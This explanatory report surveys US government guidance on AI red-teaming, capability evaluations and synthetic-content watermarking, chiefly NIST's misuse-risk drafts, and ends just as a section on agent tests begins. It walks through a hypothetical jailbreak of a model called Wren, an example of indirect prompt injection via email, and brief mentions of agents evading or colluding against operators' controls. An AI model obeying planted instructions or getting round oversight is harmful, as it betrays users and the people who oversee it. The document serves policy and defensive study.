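# US government guidelines for AI red-teaming, capability evaluations and watermarking of synthetic content

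## What the 2023 executive order asked for, and who writes the guidelines

Since 2023 the United States government has published technical guidance on testing AI systems and marking the content they produce. Some of it covers red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, and some covers capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. The rest covers synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio or text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered, and ways to label and trace it. One of these is watermarking, which embeds signals in the content that software can later detect.

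Most of this guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department that Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff develop reliable ways to measure or check things, then publish the methods for others to use. NIST is not a regulator, so it does not license AI models and cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice.

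Much of the AI work began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST continued much of the work under new instructions, and the unit that tests AI models has been renamed twice.

### What gives a guideline force

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. An order to NIST therefore binds NIST, but it binds a private company only where a law gives the president power over companies. The next president can revoke the order with a signature.

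A guideline is advice, and no official can penalise a company solely for ignoring all or part of it. A consensus standard is a text that companies, agencies and independent experts have negotiated in a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization. It is usually voluntary too, but the agreement behind it gives it weight. Customers can demand it, auditors can certify against it, and regulators often borrow it instead of writing their own. NIST tries to contribute to this process. In a briefing of March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) described a pilot project of "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares for public comment and plans to develop for submission to standards bodies. One of the first two subjects is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST's collective name for checking that a system works as intended.

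Unlike a guideline, a regulation carries penalties for companies that break it. An agency writes it under a power granted by Congress, normally after publishing a proposal and hearing objections. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, but it can require them to follow any document it cites. If a federal agency buys an AI system under a contract that requires the seller to follow a NIST guideline, the guideline becomes an enforceable obligation for that seller, while it can remain optional for a competitor without such a contract.

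Guidance can also have a softer effect. In *What's In A Name?*, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) observed of a different set of voluntary AI commitments that such promises can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. The later section on contracts and state laws covers how guidance binds today.

### The order's definitions

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects ranging from visas to privacy, and four of its definitions are relevant here.

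The first is AI red-teaming, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Dedicated teams usually do it using adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The definition is broad enough to cover both a team that checks whether a hiring tool treats applicants unequally and one that tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent.

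The order defines synthetic content as information generated or significantly modified by algorithms, "including by AI". A photograph heavily edited with ordinary software could therefore count, even if no AI was involved. The order does not define "significantly".

Watermarking is narrower, since it applies only to outputs that AI created. It means embedding information in them to verify their authenticity, or to establish where they came from and how someone has changed them. Under the definition, this information is "typically difficult to remove". That is odd to include in a definition, because how hard a watermark is to remove is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the method and the kind of content.

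The longest of the four is the dual-use foundation model. Such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, contains at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

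- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, such as trained refusals or filters, meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability. A chatbot that declines every question about pathogens can still be a dual-use model if it has the underlying knowledge. Applying the definition therefore requires finding out what the model can do without its safeguards, which is separate from finding out how well the safeguards work.

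### The assignments on testing and on synthetic content

Section 4.1(a) of the Federal Register text gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, until July 26, 2024. NIST had to write generative AI companions to two existing documents, its AI Risk Management Framework and its Secure Software Development Framework, which gives advice on building software with fewer security holes. It also had to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially where those abilities could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored automatically, for comparing models.) Finally, it had to establish guidelines and procedures to help developers, especially those building dual-use foundation models, run red-team tests. The red-teaming guidelines did not have to cover AI inside national security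 systems. The section also called for testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable tests, in coordination with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

The stated aim of the guidelines and best practices was to promote consensus industry standards. NIST's documents were therefore an early step toward those standards, and industry was expected to build on them.

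NIST recorded its work under these clauses on its website. On April 29, 2024, it announced a challenge on generative AI, and on May 28 it launched ARIA, a programme for testing AI's risks and impacts in conditions closer to real use. On July 26, the deadline, it released Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system, and the first public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). NIST listed that draft under both the capability-evaluation and red-teaming assignments, so a document about managing misuse risk also had to serve as red-teaming guidance.

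Section 4.5, on synthetic content, called for a series of documents. The Commerce Department had 240 days to give White House officials a report on existing standards, tools and methods for authenticating content, tracking its provenance, labelling synthetic content (for instance, with watermarks) and detecting it. The report also had to cover how to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and how to test software used for these purposes. NIST's *Synthetic Content* (2023) page dates a first draft to April 29, 2024, with comments due by June 2. That draft became NIST's report AI 100-4.

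Guidance on tools and practices was due 180 days after the report. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own official content. If every office had met its deadline exactly, those instructions would have been due in June 2025, about five months after the order was revoked. The section did not require private companies to watermark anything.

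### The clause that turned guidance into a duty

Section 4.2, by contrast, rested on a statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president certain powers over private industry for national defence. Biden used the act to give the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so.

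Those companies had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected both the training and the weights. They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives and report the model's results in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", which made a voluntary guideline the basis for tests whose results they had to report.

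The reports would fall due before NIST had produced its guidance, so the order included an interim rule. Until the guidance existed, companies had to include the results of any red-team testing they had done on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

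A model's size doesn't show whether it meets the definition of dual use, so the order also set provisional thresholds in computing power. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were primarily biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data centre, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Secretary could replace these numbers with better technical conditions.

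Section 4.2 required only disclosure. It set no minimum score for models and gave the Commerce Department no power to hold back a model that did badly. As written, it did not even require companies to run the tests, though a company that reported running none could have expected questions. Still, it was the only place where the order itself linked NIST's red-teaming guidance to a direct duty on AI developers.

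Two other passages in the Federal Register text could have led to obligations for people outside government, but only after further decisions by other officials. Section 4.3 required the Department of Homeland Security to work the AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. White House officials were then to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Section 4.5(d) required the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider amending them to take account of the guidance on synthetic content.

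The link in section 4.2 between red-teaming guidance and compulsory reports ended when Trump revoked the 2023 order. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry", citing his own Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025. NIST's guidelines on misuse were still a draft at the time of the revocation, so there was never any finished red-teaming guidance for the compulsory reports to use.

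Trump's later order on frontier models (the most capable ones) took a different approach. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their models. The order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that major developers may decline to take part.

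### The risk framework and its generative AI companion

Biden's order built on the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published in January 2023. The framework is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. Govern means assigning responsibility and setting policies. Map means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing and tracking the risks found, and manage means deciding which of them to act on, and how.

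The framework mostly describes outcomes and leaves the choice of method to the reader. For example, one item under the measure function calls for regular assessments that involve outside assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The framework covers provenance in less detail. It recommends tracking where training data came from to support transparency and accountability, but offers little help in determining whether a picture is real.

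The companion that section 4.1(a) called for came out in July 2024 as the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1. A NIST profile applies a general framework to a particular setting, and this one lists risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, with suggested actions for each. One action is to red-team a system for its resilience against attacks such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the material that a model reads. Another is to use methods that trace the origin of digital content and the changes made to it. These actions are more concrete than anything in the parent framework, but a company that followed both would still have to decide how many attacks to try, how many successes are too many, and which tracing method is good enough. The more specialised documents in the following sections address questions like these.

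### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Section 4.1 assigned its tasks to NIST as a whole and created no new body. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to take on much of the work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's original focus as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on how to reduce them. In 2024, NIST also launched a consortium of outside organisations to advise on measurement.

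The Commerce Department first renamed the institute on June 3, 2025, when its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

The list of tasks that the Commerce Department published with his statement is milder than the rhetoric. CAISI would still develop guidelines and best practices, make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluate models for capabilities that threaten national security. But the choice of risks and the purpose changed. Evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would assess adversaries' systems as well as American ones, looking for backdoors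 and foreign influence, and would represent the United States abroad against regulation that it considered burdensome. The new list names two of the three examples in Biden's definition of a dual-use model but not the third, the evasion of human control, although the words "such as" allow for other risks.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a reaction published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a deeper shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks partly supports both views. On paper, little was lost in testing for cyber and biological risks,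 but people who wanted the institute to look at AI's wider effects on society had reason to be disappointed.

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and it replaced the revoked order as the main source of NIST's assignments. NIST said in a March 2026 briefing that it is named in more than 25 of the plan's roughly 90 recommended actions. Several continue its earlier work: developing the science of measuring and evaluating models, continuing national security evaluations, and publishing guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations. Others give NIST new tasks, including publishing evaluations of Chinese frontier models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship, and revising the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In March 2026, NIST still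 listed the revised framework among its future products.

Synthetic content has a smaller place in the plan than it had in Biden's order. NIST's summary includes only one item on it, a recommendation to consider turning a deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. It is meant to help forensic examiners judge suspect recordings and to validate their tools for use in court. Detecting fakes after they are made is useful, but it doesn't put labels or watermarks on content.

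*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Center's director had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. That year NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium that advises the Center, and reorganised it into six task groups on subjects such as testing and evaluation, documentation, and chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* put the membership at up to about 280 organisations and noted that NIST had never publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without those records, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the members influence the guidelines.

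The third name followed from a government-wide change in vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now write "super intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, reports and policy documents where they used to write "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Arnold & Porter explained that, for now, the new term has the same meaning as the old one in federal law. It therefore covers ordinary chatbots and spam filters, although "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every domain. The order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and does not require agencies to amend documents they have already issued. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition,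 which only Congress could adopt.

NIST is updating its documents gradually. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* quotes a notice on the agency's website about updating its communications "as directed". CAISI is now CAISSI, and the mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The one small change of substance is that the list now refers to "NIST staff" instead of naming the Information Technology Laboratory, which also does much of NIST's AI work.

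The Center's work has changed more than its mission statement. After the September order, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices cover cases where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) take uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' controls. Such cases are close to the danger in Biden's definition that the 2025 list of tasks did not name.

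## The draft guidelines on misuse of powerful models

The executive order asked for red-teaming guidelines, and NIST responded with a broader document about managing risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, released on January 15, in the last week of Biden's presidency. It contains twenty voluntary practices, only one of which is mainly about red-teaming. The others concern related decisions, such as which kinds of misuse to look for, how to protect the model's weights and whether to release the model.

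### Scope, objectives and difficulties

The draft covers deliberate misuse of a model to harm public safety, a term the institute uses as shorthand for security, economic security and public health. Its examples range from helping with a chemical or biological weapon to generating child sexual abuse material. It excludes accidents and many smaller models built for a single field, although people can misuse those models too. The advice is mainly for the company that first builds a model, because that company knows the most about the design and controls how others first get access.

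It is less clear which models the guidelines cover. The definition comes from Biden's order and depends on "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models of the right general type and size. They were mostly researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and they thought that few of these models, if any, posed a serious risk. They worried that companies unsure whether their models were covered would be too cautious. They suggested settling the easy cases with examples, such as including any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and excluding models that handle only images. The second draft still uses the order's definition.

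For the models it does cover, the institute sets seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse before training the model, by looking at similar models already in use and working out who might do what with the new one.
2. Plan how to manage the risk, including the staff, time and safeguards this will take.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if theft would make misuse more likely.
4. Measure the risk, through capability evaluations and red-teaming.
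5. Mitigate the risk before release.
6. Monitor for misuse after release and respond to it, with protection for people who report problems and for outside researchers who look for them.
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

Each objective comes with practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of documents to keep. A company can choose other practices and use its records to explain why those practices work at least as well.

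The institute also lists seven difficulties that limit how far the tests can be trusted. Foundation models are general-purpose, so no developer can foresee every misuse. A model is only one element of an attack, which may also need materials, equipment and a way to deliver the harm. Developers can't reliably predict dangerous capabilities from a model's size, data or computing power. Evaluators struggle to imitate real attackers, who may have more time or rarer skills, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical. Test results may not carry over to the real world. Experts who could judge a weapons risk are scarce, and much of the relevant information is closely guarded. Finally, safeguards are brittle. A model that declines a harmful request will often comply when someone rewords it, and there are few ways to check whether safeguards would hold up in real use.

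### Marginal risk

The guidelines apply to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A chatbot that repeats an alarming recipe from a library book adds little risk. Developers should therefore consider the models and other digital tools that attackers already have, as well as obstacles outside the model, such as controls on materials. Marginal risk can vary by attacker. Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, mentions professional laboratories that could already make known pathogens, so access to a model would change less for them.

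As a hypothetical example, the maker of Wren, a general-purpose text model with 40 billion parameters, plans to sell it to small shops for answering customers' emails. The maker can't tell whether Wren meets the definition of a dual-use model but follows the guidance to be safe.

The first step is a threat profile, which briefly describes who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks would lead to harm, where the model would help and what the harm would be. In this case, fraudsters use personalised emails to steal passwords. They research a target, write a message, build a fake login page and use the passwords they collect. Wren could help with the research and the writing.

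Appendix E, on cyberattacks, has a worked example that fits this case. In it, research and writing take up 20% of the time an attack needs, and a model takes over all of that work. Each fraudster then needs only 80% of the time and can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If harm rises in proportion to attempts, the marginal risk, which is the increase over the baseline, is a quarter of the baseline. The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be so proportional. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, while attacks that take less time may attract more attackers, which would raise it.

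The estimated increase in attacks depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an older model already on the market saves fraudsters 10% of their time. Wren allows 25% more attacks than if no such models existed, but with the older model included in the baseline, the increase is from 1/0.9 to 1/0.8, or 12.5%. A marginal-risk assessment uses the smaller figure, which is fair to Wren's maker because withholding Wren would not remove the older model. But a series of developers could each find that their own model added only a little risk, while the total risk kept growing.

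### Testing what the model can do

Practice 4.1 covers capability evaluations. Developers should test a model during training, after training and once it is part of a product. They can begin with automated or otherwise cheap tests, which are useful mainly for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are inconclusive or point to a risk, they move on to slower and more precise tests. Experts can help keep the tasks realistic at each stage.

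Starting with cheap, easy tests saves money because a model that can't do an easy version of a harmful task probably can't do the full version either, so failure can end the inquiry. A model that passes needs further testing, since the full version may be much harder. The approach works less well as models improve. According to Appendix D, leading models often match human experts on tasks simpler than the misuse itself, so in biology these easy tests now clear fewer models.

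A model's failure at a task is informative only if the evaluators have tried hard to make it succeed, a process called elicitation. A model may fail because the prompt was clumsy or because it was trained to refuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore tells evaluators to maximise performance by adjusting prompts, adding scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) or fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected examples).

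Attackers may still put in more effort than the evaluators did. A company might give two engineers a week to improve a model's performance, whereas a criminal group could work on it for a year. Developers should account for any such gap when they interpret the results, but Practice 4.1 has no formula for doing so.

Overlap between the test and the training data creates the opposite problem. If a model saw the questions during training, it may recall the answers, and its score will overstate its ability. Evaluators should avoid such overlap and measure how much remains.

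Developers should also compare their results with what happened after the release of a proxy model, the institute's term for a deployed model with similar capabilities. If the proxy model got the same score and people have since used it for real attacks, a developer has reason to take that score seriously. Their records should include the tasks and results for each threat profile, a sample of the test data, and a description of the method detailed enough for someone else to repeat it.

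Wren's maker starts with a cheap test in which Wren and the older model each write 200 emails to fictional employees, and another model grades them against a rubric. Wren does better, so the maker moves on to a costlier trial with staff who have agreed to receive test emails. The evaluators give Wren web search, try many prompts and fine-tune it on persuasive letters. The links in the emails lead to a harmless page, and 12% of the volunteers click on Wren's, compared with 11% for the older model. The evaluators spent only two weeks on this elicitation, so the maker treats 12% as a low estimate.

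### What each kind of test can support

In Appendix C, the institute sorts test tasks by how closely they resemble the misuse in question.

| Test task | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| A close match for the misuse | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | Conclusions about the model's usefulness in a real attack |
| A safe proxy that needs the same capabilities | Helping a person make a safe biological agent with similar properties to a dangerous one | Much the same conclusions at less risk, if the two tasks really are alike |
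| One step of the misuse | Finding and fixing a simple flaw in a piece of malware | Weak performance is strong evidence that the model would fail at the whole task |
| A task that experts think needs similar skills | Ordinary use of the model in biology laboratories | Partial evidence, and only a rough limit on capability if the resemblance is distant |
| A much easier task | Spotting security flaws in short pieces of code | Failure suggests no significant risk, while success settles little |

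The appendix also separates absolute conclusions from relative ones. An absolute conclusion is about what a model could do in the world, and it needs a task close to real misuse, such as finding and exploiting security holes in real software. A relative conclusion compares a model's performance with that of another model, or a person, on the same test. In capture-the-flag exercises, for example, a model attacks a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Two models' scores can indicate which would be more useful to an attacker, but not whether either would be useful enough to matter.

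The trial with Wren was a safe proxy for real fraud, so the 12% figure is a rough guide to it, although volunteers who expect test emails may be warier than strangers. The comparison with the older model is more reliable because both models wrote to the same people.

Appendix D describes a shortcut that compares models. If laboratory studies have found that model A helps people substantially with making viruses, the developer of model B might conclude that B's risk is manageable because B scores significantly lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. This would spare a small company an expensive study. But B's lower score shows only that it probably helps less than A does. B could still help too much, and the comparison can't rule that out unless someone has decided how much help is acceptable.

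In biology, the tests that support the firmest conclusions can also be the most dangerous to run. The institute says only that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe proxies when a task involves making dangerous agents. In its response to the draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged NIST to recommend plainly against close-match tests on dangerous, transmissible agents. The center feared that developers might otherwise feel pressure to run hazardous experiments just to confirm that a model's answers were correct. The objection is strong because such an experiment could cause the harm that the guidelines are meant to prevent.

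### Testing whether the safeguards hold

A capability evaluation shows what a model can do when people try to get the most out of it. Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming the safeguards to find out whether an attacker could bypass them and misuse the model.

The developer first gives the red team a clear goal and chooses a metric for success, such as the share of attempts that work. The goal can be the misuse itself or a proxy task, which is a safer task that needs similar abilities. A proxy task must be at least as easy as the real misuse, after accounting for any difficulty the safeguards add. If it were harder, the team could fail at the proxy while a real attacker succeeded.

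The developer then chooses people who are likely to succeed. Expertise matters, as do diverse perspectives, independence from the developer and incentives that don't conflict with the goal, as a bonus tied to the launch date would. The developer compares the team's skills, time and money with those of a realistic attacker. If the team falls short, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access to the model or by splitting a hard task into parts. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. It may also need legal protection, such as a waiver of the terms of service, because its members will do things that those terms forbid.

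Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. Some can only send requests through an API, a connection that lets outside software use the model on the developer's servers. Others might have the weights and could change the model itself. The institute advises developers to consider each level of access and find the lowest one at which the red team reaches its goal. It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product.

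Testing a model both with and without its safeguards helps evaluators avoid two mistakes. Evaluators who test only the finished product can miss a capability hidden by refusals, which someone could still use after finding a new way around the safeguards or stealing the weights. Testing only the model without safeguards may lead them to overstate the danger of a product whose safeguards work well.

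After each exercise, the developer should record the risk it addressed, its goal, the red team's composition and expertise, and the time, resources and access the team had. The developer should also summarize the results broadly and include the team's own view of them. Without these details, readers couldn't tell whether a report of no serious problems came after a month of testing by experts or an afternoon by interns.

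Four outsiders, including a former fraud investigator, have two weeks to red-team Wren. Their goal is to get Wren to write 100 convincing fraudulent emails to fictional employees in one day, using an ordinary customer account. Wren refuses direct requests, but the team gets 90 emails by claiming to run security training. The maker then adds a filter on Wren's output and limits on new accounts, and the team gets six emails in a second round. When the maker hands over the weights, the team trains the refusals away within a day and runs Wren without the filter, so the safeguards work only as long as the weights stay private.

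### The release decision

Before releasing Wren, its maker has to estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Under Practice 5.3, a developer that can't manage this risk adequately could add safeguards, take more time to improve the estimate, or release the model to fewer people. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after the release. It suggests a larger margin where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

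The draft is fairly specific up to this point, but it has no rule for deciding whether six fraudulent emails a day are too many. Appendix E points out that some attacks let a model try repeatedly, while others require it to succeed on nearly every attempt. A fraudster who can open a new account each morning might be content with six emails. Wren's maker has to weigh that against its own tolerance for risk. Another company with the same results could make the opposite choice, and both would be following the guidance if they recorded their reasons.

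Appendix D comes closest to a scale, sorting chemical and biological capabilities into three groups. Capabilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse may merit identity checks and monitoring. For those with serious potential for harm, a developer might also check the user's institution. Capabilities with almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders, may call for highly restricted access. The appendix places sample tasks in each group but gives no test score at which these controls become necessary. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for more detail on this point, linking mitigations to levels of risk or harm.

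The draft's list of difficulties suggests that nobody could yet defend a precise number, which is a good reason not to set a single one. But a developer can set its own threshold before it sees the results, as the first draft had recommended.

### From the July draft to the January draft

Practice 2.1 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked each organisation to identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable. Organisations were to set a threshold for every threat profile, weighing the model's benefits against the risks. In January 2025 the institute replaced this practice with advice to match mitigations to expected capabilities and to consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances".

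Other changes point the same way:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Choose people for their ability to succeed, with independence as one factor |
| Showing that misuse is unlikely | Verify that an adequately resourced red team can't misuse the model | Evaluate whether such a team can misuse it |
| Release | Proceed only with adequate management of the risk; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | If adequate management isn't possible, decide whether to modify or delay |
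| Last resort | Perhaps don't develop the model at all | Perhaps delay its development |
| Sharing information on risk management | Include independent recipients who can disclose failings publicly | Share with other developers and companies in the supply chain to advance the science |

These small edits all give the developer more room. The change to red teams may matter most, because a company can now follow Practice 4.2 with a team of its own employees if it thinks they are the most capable people available. Some parts of the second draft are no softer. Developers should still adjust or halt work on a model that depends on secrecy for its safety if they learn of a greater risk of theft. The section on reporting misuse, which had covered only employees and contractors, now includes concerns from the public.

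NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, mentions neither the loss of the thresholds nor the change to red teams. It presents the revision as an expansion, and the document did more than double in length. The institute added Appendix C on measurement, Appendices D and E on particular dangers, and advice for eight groups beyond the original developers, from cloud providers to the public. It also made marginal risk more prominent. The July draft had already asked developers to compare a model with the other resources available to an attacker, but the January draft added that comparison to its stated scope.

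Another aim was to make the guidelines more useful to developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. One addition is the suggestion to offer a model through an API before releasing its weights. The developer can then see how people use the model before making a release that can't be undone.

### What the comments changed

NIST says more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, and some additions in the second draft closely match their requests. For example, the second draft has a marginal-risk framework, more attention to differences between open and closed models, and a role for companies other than the original developer, all of which Abbate and Lekas had requested for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group.

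SIIA was less successful on feasibility. It had asked the institute to mark as "aspirational" any practice that depended on future research, but the institute instead added a footnote acknowledging that the state of the science may put some objectives partly out of reach. The footnote doesn't identify which of the twenty practices a developer can carry out fully today. Abbate and Lekas also warned that lawmakers might copy the text into regulation without allowing for these difficulties. Their concern that disclosing details of safeguards could help attackers was weaker, because the July draft had already advised developers not to disclose details that would make the safeguards ineffective.

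The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, though its announcement doesn't list them. The new material on open models fits the coalition's interests, but other groups had asked for similar changes, so the overlap doesn't prove that the coalition influenced NIST.

The comments differed on thresholds. Schuett and colleagues had argued against deciding on a release by comparing an estimate of risk with a risk threshold, which combines the probability and severity of harm. They preferred a broader approach that could include capability thresholds, which trigger specific mitigations when a model reaches a certain level of ability. The institute's new practice of matching capabilities to mitigations partly follows this approach, but it doesn't set the level of ability that triggers them. The Center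 for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to recommend that companies determine unacceptable levels of risk before they measure anything. The center had the better argument on timing, because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can place it just above its model's score.

Commenters also disagreed about the draft's structure. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended reorganising the objectives around a model's lifecycle, from before training to after an incident. The Safety Institute kept its seven objectives and added a diagram showing where each falls in the lifecycle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) called for a further change, to seven distinct stages, because overlapping stages could make it hard to tell when to apply a particular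 measure.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the second draft "a marked improvement" and welcomed its advice for the wider supply chain. But it asked the institute to explicitly encourage developers to use independent experts for threat profiles, evaluations and red teams. For red teams, this would have restored much of the July draft's wording. The group also wanted the guidelines to state the purpose of each document developers should keep, since vague records may not be useful to the people they are meant for. The draft already advised developers to maintain users' privacy when monitoring, but the group wanted it to more specifically favour techniques that show developers only anonymised and aggregated information about people's conversations.

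Two other responses concerned evidence that safeguards work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted developers to measure how much each safeguard reduces risk. It suggested doing this in studies of how much a model helps people, with different groups of participants using versions with different levels of protection. This would fill a gap, since red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails without showing how much it hampers a typical attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would continually review which misuse they caught, which they missed and why their mitigations failed, and share the lessons with other companies. The draft already recommended periodic checks on detection systems, so the main additions were the failure analysis and the sharing.

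The same institute also suggested treating an AI model as a possible insider threat, citing agents that drift from their intended scope and might even collude to get around controls. This suggestion fits poorly in a document about people who misuse models, and the commenters described the topic as an emerging area where research was still underdeveloped.

### Whether NIST finished the text

Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025, after Trump had revoked the order that the draft cited as one of its foundations. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the document as "in consultation" and records no event after that closing date, but it may be out of date. NIST's announcement of the second draft was last updated in February 2025, so it does not show what happened after comments closed. It is unconfirmed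 whether NIST later finished, replaced or renumbered the draft.

A company or agency that cites NIST AI 800-1 in a contract should specify which draft it means. The July version would commit a developer to setting risk thresholds and relying on outside red teams, neither of which the January version would require.

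## Red-teaming AI agents in tests and public competitions

The misuse guidelines mostly concern people who set out to do harm with a model, like the fraudsters in the Wren example. An AI agent can also do harm when its user means well. Agents use tools such as email, a web browser or a command line, and they read material that other people wrote. In agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this material and the agent follows them, so the attacker doesn't need to communicate with the agent directly.

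Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails, and an email from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the user's files. The agent may follow that instruction too, because it receives the user's request and the stranger's email as parts of a single input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as the latest form of an old computer security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

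### The January 2025 tests

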